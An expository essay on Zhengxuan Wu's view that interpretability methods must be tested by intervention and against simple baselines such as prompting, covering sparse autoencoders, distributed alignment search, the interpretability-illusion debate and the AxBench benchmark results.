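# Zhengxuan Wu on how interpretability methods should be judged

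## What Wu argues, and in which texts

Zhengxuan Wu is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He did his doctorate at Stanford from 2022 to 2026 under Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts. In 2025 he became a research fellow at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, where he developed methods for tracing which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour.

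Wu argues that a method for reading or changing a model's internals must be shown to work by intervention, on a concrete task, against simple alternatives such as writing a better prompt. In January 2025, Wu described his interest as understanding language models "and, thus, controlling them". This link between understanding and control explains much of his position. Someone who understands a mechanism should be able to change it, and other people can measure the change and compare it with simpler ways of getting the same effect. Most of the texts have several authors, and different groups of them make different parts of the argument.

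### Activations, features and steering

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) for every token. This vector is called the token's activation, or representation, at that layer.

Much work on activations starts from two hypotheses, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) adopted in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The first is that a network represents a meaningful concept as a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call such a direction a feature. The second is that networks hold more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles,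 but for vastly more that are nearly so.

If a concept has a direction *w*, that direction can be used for concept detection and representation steering. Concept detection measures how far an activation *h* points along *w* and uses that number to decide whether the text contains the concept. Representation steering, in its simplest form, replaces *h* with *h* + α*w* while the model runs, where α, the steering factor, sets the strength of the change. More broadly, steering means any way of moving a model's output towards a chosen concept. Two older ways are writing an instruction into the prompt and finetuning the model, which means training it further on suitable examples.

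All this presupposes that somebody has found *w*. With labelled examples it is fairly easy: collect texts with the concept and texts without it, and subtract one average activation from the other. But this only finds concepts that a researcher has already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get round that. It is a small separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features out of a very large stock. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature *i* is on an activation **x**:

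$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder holds a vector **d** for each of the *F* features, and tries to rebuild the activation by adding these vectors up in proportion to how active the features are:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

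The vectors **w** and **d** and the offsets *b* and **c** are what the SAE learns. Training pushes down two quantities at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which drives most features to zero on any given token, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because the SAE could otherwise reduce it without becoming any sparser, by shrinking every *f* and lengthening every **d** to match.

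The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and roughly 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the SAE may have missed a sizeable part of what the model computed.

An SAE's features come without names. Researchers name them by reading the texts on which each feature is most active, or by automatic labelling, in which a language model reads those texts and writes the description. The features that Templeton and colleagues named included some for deception, power-seeking, bias, flaws in computer code, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Such features looked like a way to control the model, because each one's decoder vector is a direction in the model's own activation space and so can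 be used to turn the labelled concept up or down.

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let anyone talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that this was "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, not a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's text) or finetuning.

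That contrast concerns how the company produced the effect and does not address whether a system prompt would have worked just as well. Potts has since objected that the original work made no comparison with simple prompting. Templeton and colleagues did acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to evaluate whether their features captured the model's computations faithfully, and no gold standard for the quality of an SAE, so they used the training loss as a stand-in.

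### Interventions, shared tasks and a prompt to beat

The oldest part of Wu's position is his demand for intervention. In 2022 he and Atticus Geiger shared first authorship of two papers that built interventions on activations into the training of networks. In 2023 they were again equal first authors of the paper that introduced distributed alignment search, which learns which directions in activation space have a predicted effect on the output. All this work is based on the idea that a feature can track a concept without affecting the output. A feature may become active at every mention of a bridge while something else determines what the model writes next. To find out whether the feature has an effect, one has to change it and watch the output.

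Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, turned this into a test of automatic labels. Wu was the fourth of five authors. They read each of GPT-4's descriptions of individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, as two claims. The observational claim was that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. The interventional claim was that the neuron carries the concept's effect on the model's behavior. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. The study tested neurons rather than SAE features, so the result does not directly apply to SAEs. It does show that a fluent and confident label is weak evidence of function, and SAE research relies heavily on such labels.

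In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue for judging methods on shared tasks. Wu and Aryaman Arora were equal first authors, and the six others included Geiger, Manning and Potts. Wu and colleagues objected that researchers had proposed many techniques for steering models through their activations, including SAEs, while people who needed to steer a model used prompting and finetuning, and no benchmark allowed a direct comparison. AxBench scores all of these methods on steering and concept detection. Its subtitle gives the main result, that even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

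The two tasks are close to what Templeton and colleagues set out to show for each feature: that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that intervening on the feature produces the relevant behaviour. The two groups largely agree on what a good feature should do, but differ on the evidence. Templeton and colleagues illustrated these properties on features they had picked for their straightforward interpretations, whereas AxBench measures how well a method does, compared with the alternatives, on concepts that were not picked to suit it.

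Wu made the third demand as sole author, in the July 2025 blog post *On representation steering*. One of the three points that open the post is "Always start with a simple (i.e., prompting) baseline". His example is again the Golden Gate Bridge. Anyone who wants a model to keep bringing it up can add a system prompt telling it to do so. Wu also disputes a common defence of representation steering, that it is at least efficient. He calculates that the overhead of a steering prompt becomes negligible once the conversation runs to a few thousand tokens, and he asks researchers to report the efficiency of new methods properly.

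Whether prompting is a suitable baseline depends on what a method is for. If the goal is a model that talks about bridges, prompting is a fair comparison, and a new method should either beat it or offer some other advantage. But Anthropic also presented its demonstration as a sign that its researchers were beginning to understand how the model works. That claim needs a different baseline, because a prompt reveals nothing about the model's internals.

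At Transluce, Wu and Arora, again as equal first authors, tested whether SAE features explain a model's behaviour more compactly than its ordinary neurons do (Arora, Wu and colleagues 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). They found a small set of units, set all the others to their average values, and checked whether Llama 3.1 8B still preferred "are" to "is" after "The parents". Earlier comparisons had taken their units from the output of a layer's neuron block, where a final step has already mixed the neurons together. Taking the neurons before this step cut the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. When they also used a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and the advantage of SAE features disappeared. The test covered only subject–verb agreement in four sentence templates,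 but if the finding holds more widely, part of the apparent superiority of SAEs came from a badly chosen baseline.

Wu does not oppose working with activations. He has built several steering methods, beginning with representation finetuning in 2024, so he has a professional stake in the success of such methods and of methods that learn from labels, which compete with SAEs. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues say that methods that use labels and methods that don't can complement each other, and that activation steering could still improve. They also concede that some SAE features are poorly labelled. The benchmark may then be testing a feature on a concept it never represented, and a low score would be evidence against the label rather than the feature.

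In the blog post, Wu also concedes that prompts are vulnerable to prompt injection and jailbreaks, inputs that override the developer's instructions. This matters most when the developer wants to keep something out of the output. Wu thinks editing activations could be a safer and more robust way to do that reliably, and he cites a method he and his co-authors trained for it. His rule is about which method to try first, so a representation method can still turn out to be better.

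### Whether the field should have benchmarks at all

Before *AxBench*, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, who both contributed to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, raised a more basic objection in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They questioned whether interpretability was ready for fixed measures. They argue that a mature science can rely on numbers because it has a narrow set of hypotheses and knows what its instruments measure. Interpretability has neither, and it is still unclear whether it even makes sense to think of a model in terms of features. A physicist in the 1800s comparing theories of why the sun shines would have missed the right answer, however careful the measurements, because nobody had yet thought of nuclear physics. In such a period, researchers first need to find out which hypotheses are worth testing, and a single score gives them little help with that.

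They are harsher about papers that define a metric, declare that it stands for some property, and then carefully measure it. Error bars don't show whether the metric tracks the property. Their example is their own team's attempt at a new way of training sparse dictionaries. The summary statistics looked promising, and the researchers realized these were misleading only when they inspected the features by eye.

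Olah and Jermyn instead trust structure too rich to be an accident. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells needed no significance test, because neither noise nor a flaw in the microscope could have produced anything so intricate. They admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with this kind of work, and they do not reject quantitative research. They want numbers to come from observation and to be treated with suspicion at first.

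Potts answered them in 2026, writing for himself, so his reply should not count as Wu's view. He has some sympathy with the case for free exploration, but he began his career in linguistics, where Minimalism, which Noam Chomsky presented as a "program" in 1995, has yet to become a theory after thirty years of intense study. His main argument is that in a field without benchmarks, fashion decides which work gets attention. A well-known group gets it for whatever it does, while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. With benchmarks, an outsider with an odd idea can at least point to a good score. Potts grants that benchmarks may also tempt people to polish old ideas, and thinks the remedy is to make more benchmarks. His group built AxBench in a few months with very little money, and a company like Anthropic could afford a new variant every week.

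Both sides have a stake in AxBench. Potts co-authored it, and Olah and Jermyn have done much of their own work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which did badly on it, although AxBench did not test the SAEs their team had trained on Claude. They are also partly talking about different things. Potts is worried about how a field distributes its attention, while Olah and Jermyn are worried about whether a number measures what people think it measures. Benchmarks that are easy to make do help with the second worry up to a point, because a field can throw a bad one away and write another. They would not have helped with the sparse dictionaries, whose statistics looked fine until somebody examined the features, because a new benchmark that missed the same problem would have looked fine too.

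## Intervention experiments: does a feature affect what the model does?

A common way to look for information in a model is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's activations. If a probe can predict from the activation on "Paris" that the city is in Europe, the activation contains that information, but later layers may not use it.

An interchange intervention tests whether a model uses the information that an activation seems to store. In an arithmetic example from Potts, a model correctly answers 16 to "2 * (3 + 5)", and researchers suspect that a particular activation stores the inner sum, 8. They run the model on "3 * (2 + 1)" and record the same activation there. Then they run the first problem again with the recorded activation in place of the original. If the activation stores the inner sum, the model should now compute 2 × 3 and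 answer 6. If it still answers 16, the swap made no difference, and if it answers 9, the activation probably stores the final result instead. One correct prediction is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of problems and report the interchange accuracy, which is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

Researchers can also set an activation to zero, or to its average, and see what the model can no longer do. This can show that the model relies on something at that point. An interchange intervention is a more demanding test, because the hypothesis has to predict the model's new answer.

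### Swapping labelled neurons

The 2023 audit of neuron descriptions written by GPT-4 used this kind of swap. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions GPT-4 had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test sentences where its description predicted activity, and the description covered only half of the sentences on which the neuron was active. The original scores did not reflect these errors because each was based on ten text samples, five of them chosen for high activity. A neuron that responds only to "2000" could be described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001" and still score almost perfectly, since "2001" would rarely appear in the ten samples.

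For the causal half of the audit, Huang and colleagues wrote next-word tasks that depend on a concept, such as converting miles or naming a country's capital, and swapped the neurons whose descriptions matched the concept. On most tasks this had about as much effect as swapping randomly chosen neurons. A cruder rule, choosing the neurons that are active on the relevant words and inactive on others, worked far better. So some groups of neurons did affect the answers, but the descriptions didn't identify them. These groups were large, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

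### Learning which directions to swap

If a concept is spread over many neurons, swapping those neurons also swaps whatever else they encode. Distributed alignment search (DAS) gets round this by swapping only along certain directions in activation space. It changes the activation **b** of the first input, called the base, as follows:

$$\mathbf{b} \leftarrow \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{R}^{\top}(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{R}\mathbf{b})$$

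**s** is the activation that the model computes on the second input, called the source. The base activation **b** and **s** are both lists of *n* numbers. **R** is a matrix whose *d* rows are directions of length one at right angles to each other. **Rb** and **Rs** are the positions of the base and the source along these directions. The edit subtracts **Rb** from **Rs**, uses the transpose **R**ᵀ to turn the difference back into a vector of *n* numbers, and adds that vector to **b**. This gives the base the source's position along the chosen directions and leaves the rest of the base activation unchanged.

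To learn **R**, researchers first write their hypothesis as a small program, for instance one that adds the numbers in the brackets and then multiplies. They perform the swap in the program to get the answer the model ought to produce, here 6. They then make the edit in the model and use gradient descent to adjust **R**, but not the model's weights, so that the model gives 6 a higher probability. After training on many such pairs, they test **R** on pairs it was not trained on.

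The original DAS requires researchers to choose *d*, the number of directions to swap, in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number as well. Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model finetuned to follow instructions. The task was to determine whether a price lay between two limits, and Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote four programs for the task. The first checks the price against the lower limit as a separate step, and the second does so for both limits. The third calculates the midpoint of the range and measures the price's distance from it, while the fourth passes the whole range on as one unit. All four always give the right answer, so Alpaca's answers alone could not show which program it resembled.

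The swaps separated the two programs with limit checks from the other two. Those with limit checks reached interchange accuracies of 0.90 and 0.86 at the best position in the model, where random directions gave about 0.50. The other two reached 0.70 and 0.72, against about 0.60 for random directions. The directions that Wu and colleagues learned for prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars worked equally well for prices between 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. Accuracy also stayed at 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the instruction or when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

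They also ran Boundless DAS on a network of the same kind with random weights, which could not do the task. It still found directions with an interchange accuracy of up to 69%, slightly more than the 66% that comes from always giving the most frequent answer. It even found directions that pushed the untrained network towards the words "dog" and "give". A search this flexible will find something in almost any large network, so a good score on the original task is weak evidence by itself. The transfer tests are much better evidence, because the random network's accuracy fell to zero in them while Alpaca's barely changed. The experiment could only compare programs that someone had already proposed, and Wu and colleagues accept that a program that passes may not be the only correct description.

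### Changing one attribute and sparing the others

An edit can have the predicted effect and a dozen others besides. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark that penalises such side effects. Take a model that is completing a sentence about which continent Paris is in, and swap in the supposed continent feature from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". Make the same swap while the model is completing "People in Paris speak", and it should still answer "French". The first requirement gives the Cause score and the second the Iso score (for isolation), and the overall score is their average:

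$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The table gives some of the overall scores for Llama2-7B, in per cent, on entities and on sentence templates that were not in the methods' training data.

| Method | What it learns from | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
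| Sparse autoencoder | Unlabelled activations; a classifier then picks the features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | Swaps that should change the answer | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Swaps that should change the answer and swaps that should not | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Huang and colleagues developed Multi-task DAS, which trains on the two quantities that the benchmark measures, so its lead is not surprising. They also trained the SAE themselves, with about 16,000 features, far fewer than the largest SAEs have. The comparison therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that methods that learn from interventions do better at making precise interventions of the same kind. It also showed that none of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Since the methods had different training objectives,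 the most likely explanation is that Llama2-7B itself links these attributes.

### Can a successful swap be an illusion?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a swap along a direction the model never uses can still produce the predicted answer. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals *x*. Only the third value carries the input to the output. The first has no connection to the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is zero for every input.

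With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along the direction that mixes the first two values equally changes the base's hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the edit uses the difference between the inputs' first values to change the second value, which no ordinary input changes. The result makes the direction appear to store the input, although it does not.

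Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In their task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and it has to supply "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in the neuron block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to this task. Swapping along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while swapping the block's entire activation did not reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, the effect fell to 13.5%. In the activation that layer 8 passes to the next layer, however, DAS found a direction that reversed the preference, and further experiments confirmed that the model used it.

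In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues rejected the word "illusion". They regard such directions as real facts about how a network represents things, which a good method should be able to find. They also used the toy network to argue against its inventors. The third hidden value in that network undoubtedly carries the signal, but its direction also has a part that cannot affect the output. When Wu and colleagues removed that part, the swap from 1 to 5 gave only 1.8, and they concluded that the test would reject a good direction. But they got 1.8 because they used the rest of the direction at its shortened length. The test requires a swap along the line on which that remainder lies, so the remainder must be scaled back to length one. The output is then 5, and the counterexample fails.

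Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. The direction in the neuron block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in the Alpaca study, and they read that as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own. Their defence is weaker for a second task, recalling facts, where they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found this way may not work for any other facts.

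The two sides later disagreed less. Geiger became a co-author of the published version of the paper he had criticised. Potts, who also signed the reply, wrote in 2026 that the structure in these examples is mathematically real, but that he is not sure anyone studying the model should care about a pathway that no input could ever activate.

The dispute reflects a wider problem, which is that edited activations may never occur naturally. Huang and colleagues had favoured interchange interventions because these set a feature to a value that it takes on some real input. But the rest of the activation comes from a different input, and the network may never produce the combination on its own, as with (3, 2, 1) in the toy network. Grant and colleagues, Potts among them, measured this effect in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). They compared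 edited activations with natural ones for DAS, for SAEs and for a method that shifts activations along a difference between averages. With all three, the edited activations lay further from the natural ones than natural samples lay from each other, even where the edits had the predicted effect on behaviour. According to Potts, some of this divergence is harmless, and the group developed a version of DAS that reduces it while keeping the effects. An edit can therefore achieve high interchange accuracy while working through a dormant pathway, so researchers need a separate check for that.

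### Methods powerful enough to find anything

DAS can only swap along straight directions. Some concepts may have a more complicated encoding, which curved transformations might capture. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the transformation is unrestricted, passing the test is no evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some transformation makes every swap give the predicted answer. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output is reachable from every layer. Both assumptions are roughly true of language models.

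The problem also appeared in practice. On the task with Mary and John, their non-linear version of DAS reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. It was also almost perfectly accurate throughout the training of a 410-million-parameter model, including long before the model could do the task. With straight directions, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe in linear encoding, but that they cannot justify the inclination formally.

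In another experiment, they trained the non-linear method on some names and tested it on others, and its accuracy fell sharply. The theorem guarantees that a perfect transformation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that what they learned would work on new cases. Potts considers tests on new cases the best protection against spurious structure, but he doubts they are enough against methods this powerful. Such tests are also impossible once a researcher has trained on every relevant example. So a successful DAS experiment supports a hypothesis about the model only if we assume that the model encodes the concept linearly.

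### What the demand for intervention rules out

Potts points out that nearly every method in the field, not just DAS, can serve as the basis for an intervention. For example, researchers can push activations along a linear probe's weight vector, or turn an SAE feature up or down. RAVEL tested SAEs and probes with the same swaps as DAS. Potts therefore thinks it unproductive to sort methods into causal and non-causal ones, and asks instead what conclusions a method supports when used in a particular way.

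Interchange interventions also need carefully matched pairs of inputs, a practical drawback that Potts acknowledges. Swapping the inner sum makes sense between "2 * (3 + 5)" and "3 * (2 + 1)", but it is unclear what to swap if one of the problems is "(1 + 2) * (3 + 5)". For a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, a swap usually has no single correct answer. Steering, the causal test that AxBench uses, needs no matched pairs because one can judge whether the concept appears in the generated text.

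## AxBench: steering and detection compared with simple baselines

In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues compare how well different methods bring an unrelated concept into a language model's answer to an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a recipe. They also compare how well the methods detect concepts in existing texts. The benchmark uses the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and covers two layers of each model. For each layer, Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma models.

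### Training examples and harder negatives

Each concept has 144 training examples, 72 that contain it and 72 that don't, and the full set costs less than a cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes the positive examples. It first classifies the concept as belonging to ordinary text, code or mathematics, so that a concept like "programming code contains syntactic errors" yields faulty code rather than remarks about faulty code. It then answers randomly chosen instructions of that kind and works the concept into each answer. The negative examples are the Gemma model's normal answers to instructions of all three kinds, and Wu and colleagues reuse them for every concept.

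Because GPT-4o-mini writes all the positives and Gemma all the negatives, a detector could do well on such data just by distinguishing the two models' writing styles. The evaluation data make this harder by including extra negatives in which GPT-4o-mini uses a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept about bridges, one might be a text about the card game. A detector that relies on GPT-4o-mini's style, or on the word "bridge", will wrongly flag that text.

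### Learning a direction from the examples

Difference-in-means (DiffMean) is the simplest method that learns from these labels. *H*⁺ is the set of activations on all tokens of the positive examples, and *H*⁻ is the set on all tokens of the negative ones. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{\mathbf{h}\in H^+}\mathbf{h} \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{\mathbf{h}\in H^-}\mathbf{h}$$

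Wu and colleagues scale **w** to length one. To detect the concept, they compute the dot product **h** · **w** for every token and take the highest value as the text's score. To steer, they replace **h** with **h** + α**w**, where α again sets the strength of the change.

AxBench uses the direction from a linear probe in the same two ways, to detect a concept and to steer the model. Gradient descent adjusts **w** until its dot product with each token's representation predicts whether the text is a positive or a negative example. With an SAE, AxBench picks the feature whose label matches the concept, detects the concept with that feature's encoder, and steers by adding its decoder vector.

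ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced alongside the benchmark, trains one direction, **w**, for both detection and steering. For each training text, it computes **h** · **w** for every token and sets negative results to zero. It averages the *k* highest of these scores, multiplies **w** by that average, and adds the result to every activation in the text. Gradient descent then adjusts **w**, but not the model's weights, to make the edited model more likely to produce the example answers that contain the concept. A penalty keeps the scores of the other tokens low. After training, Wu and colleagues use the direction the same way they use the one from DiffMean. Unlike a probe, ReFT-r1 learns from how adding **w** changes the model's output.

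### Word counts detect concepts almost as well

AxBench measures detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the four layers, DiffMean scored 0.942, the probe 0.940 and ReFT-r1 0.938. Prompting, in which a language model is asked to rate the presence of the concept, scored 0.929. The SAEs scored 0.695, meaning they ranked the negative example higher about three times in ten.

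Wu and colleagues also included a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and uses nothing from inside the model, and it scored 0.914. Word counts alone are therefore enough to do well on this test, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini made the concepts fairly obvious when it worked them into its answers. A score above 0.9 is not much evidence that a method has found anything interesting in the model's activations.

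The SAEs' low score fairly clearly comes from how their features were matched to concepts. The other methods that use activations learned each concept from labelled examples, while the SAE features were matched using only their automatic labels. To make the comparison fairer, Wu and colleagues also used the training examples to choose the feature with the highest AUROC for each concept. This raised the SAEs' detection score to 0.917, about the same as counting words. The SAEs did contain features that tracked the concepts, but the matching labels often belonged to other features.

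### Scoring a steered answer

For steering, Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of requests for testing how well models follow instructions. A language model acts as judge and gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept (*C*), how closely it relates to the instruction (*I*) and how fluent it is (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

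$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C}+\dfrac{1}{I}+\dfrac{1}{F}}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. An answer with 2, 1 and 2 gets 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5, while one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. Without this rule, a method could get a respectable score by making the model write "bridge" repeatedly, which expresses the concept but is useless as an answer.

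The best steering factor differs between methods and concepts, so Wu and colleagues choose it using five of the ten instructions and report the score on the other five. The table gives the averages over the four layers, together with the detection scores.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
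| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |

For the prompting baseline, a language model turns each concept into a short steering prompt, which goes before the user's instruction. LoRA is a common form of finetuning that trains a small set of additional weights. LoReFT is a version of the representation finetuning that Wu and others introduced in 2024. It edits activations rather than weights, though Wu and colleagues class it as finetuning. LoReFT came second, so the results don't count against editing activations in general. The methods that scored poorly make simpler edits, adding a single direction taken from averages, a probe or an SAE.

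Most answers steered with SAEs or DiffMean scored zero. Scores range from 0 to 2, and the lowest score above zero is 1, for an answer that gets 1 on all three criteria. The SAE average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of SAE-steered answers scored zero. For DiffMean the figure is at least 76%. Prompting scored above zero on at least 44% of answers, and possibly on as many as 89%.

The claim in the paper's subtitle, that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, holds for steering mainly because of prompting. DiffMean also did better than the SAEs, but neither worked most of the time, and concept by concept, DiffMean's win rate against the SAEs was only 58.7%. ReFT-r1's win rate was 81.8% in the paper's table, though the main text gives 88.0%.

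Prompting also gained the most from the larger model. On the leaderboard Wu and colleagues publish with their code, prompting's average score rises from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while DiffMean stays at 0.24 and ReFT-r1 falls slightly, from 0.57 to 0.52. A larger model is usually better at following instructions, which helps a prompt but not a fixed vector. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these scores give no reason to expect simple steering vectors to catch up as models grow.

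### Why a good detector can be bad at steering

In AxBench, DiffMean, the probe and ReFT-r1 score almost equally on detection, but ReFT-r1 steers more than twice as well as DiffMean and more than five times as well as the probe. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not change their steering score. A researcher who ran only the detection test would have no reason to prefer ReFT-r1 to a probe. These results strongly support Wu's demand that researchers test a direction by intervening on it.

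A detector relies on whatever best separates the two groups of texts, which may be only a minor part of the concept's effect on the activations. Suppose a concept raises one number in the activation by 10 on average, but that number also varies by about 10 from text to text for other reasons. The concept raises a second number by only 1, but that number otherwise varies by just 0.1. A good detector relies almost entirely on the second number because it indicates the concept much more reliably. Steering along the detector's direction then mostly changes the second number, even if the later layers respond mainly to the first.

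Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this trade-off with a family of directions that runs from a detector of this kind to DiffMean:

$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

Δ**μ** is the difference between the two averages, *I* is the identity matrix, and the matrix Σ describes how much the activations vary within each group of texts. In the example above, with λ at zero, the formula divides each number's difference by its variance, giving 10 / 100 = 0.1 for the first number and 1 / 0.01 = 100 for the second. As λ grows, Σ matters less and the direction approaches DiffMean.

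Sadeghi and Becker tried this on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. Stronger steering disturbs a model more, so they compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to DiffMean than the best detectors were. When they repeated the test at ten depths in each model, this held in 59 of 60 cases. The best detector had only 21 to 64% of DiffMean's steering effect for truthfulness, but it steered about as well as DiffMean for sentiment.

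These directions come from a formula rather than training, so the study doesn't directly explain why AxBench's probe scored 0.098. DiffMean was a worse detector than the best direction in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 against 0.96 to 0.98, but in AxBench it did about as well as the probe. AxBench's concepts may be easier to detect, since even word counts do well on them.

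Another reason for the gap is that most changes to a model's activations have little effect on its later layers. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, calculated how strongly a small change in each direction alters next-token probabilities. In the four models they examined, this sensitivity was concentrated in roughly 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions. Adding a DiffMean direction typically changed the output 26% more than adding a probe's direction of the same length.

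They then trained probes that could use only the 128 most influential directions for each concept. The median steering score rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and the new probes often steered about as well as DiffMean. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, so most of the information a detector needs was also available along directions that affect the output. Ordinary probe training doesn't favor those directions, because it rewards only correct classification.

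Shafran and Geva also found that steering depends heavily on the context. At strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. This makes AxBench a hard test for steering vectors, because it can call for words that are unlikely in context, such as words about bridges in a recipe. A prompt avoids this difficulty by changing the context.

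### The judge, the models and the labels

All the steering scores depend on one automatic judge. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared a similar judge with researchers, who rated 1,200 outputs on the same three criteria without knowing which method had produced them. The judge agreed with the researchers least on whether an answer related to its instruction. In 176 cases the researchers gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Such leniency generally raises scores, but it changes the ranking of methods only if some benefit from it more than others.

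Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, point out that AxBench measures side effects only through fluency and the relevance of the answer. A steered model could become worse at mathematics or easier to jailbreak without its AxBench score falling.

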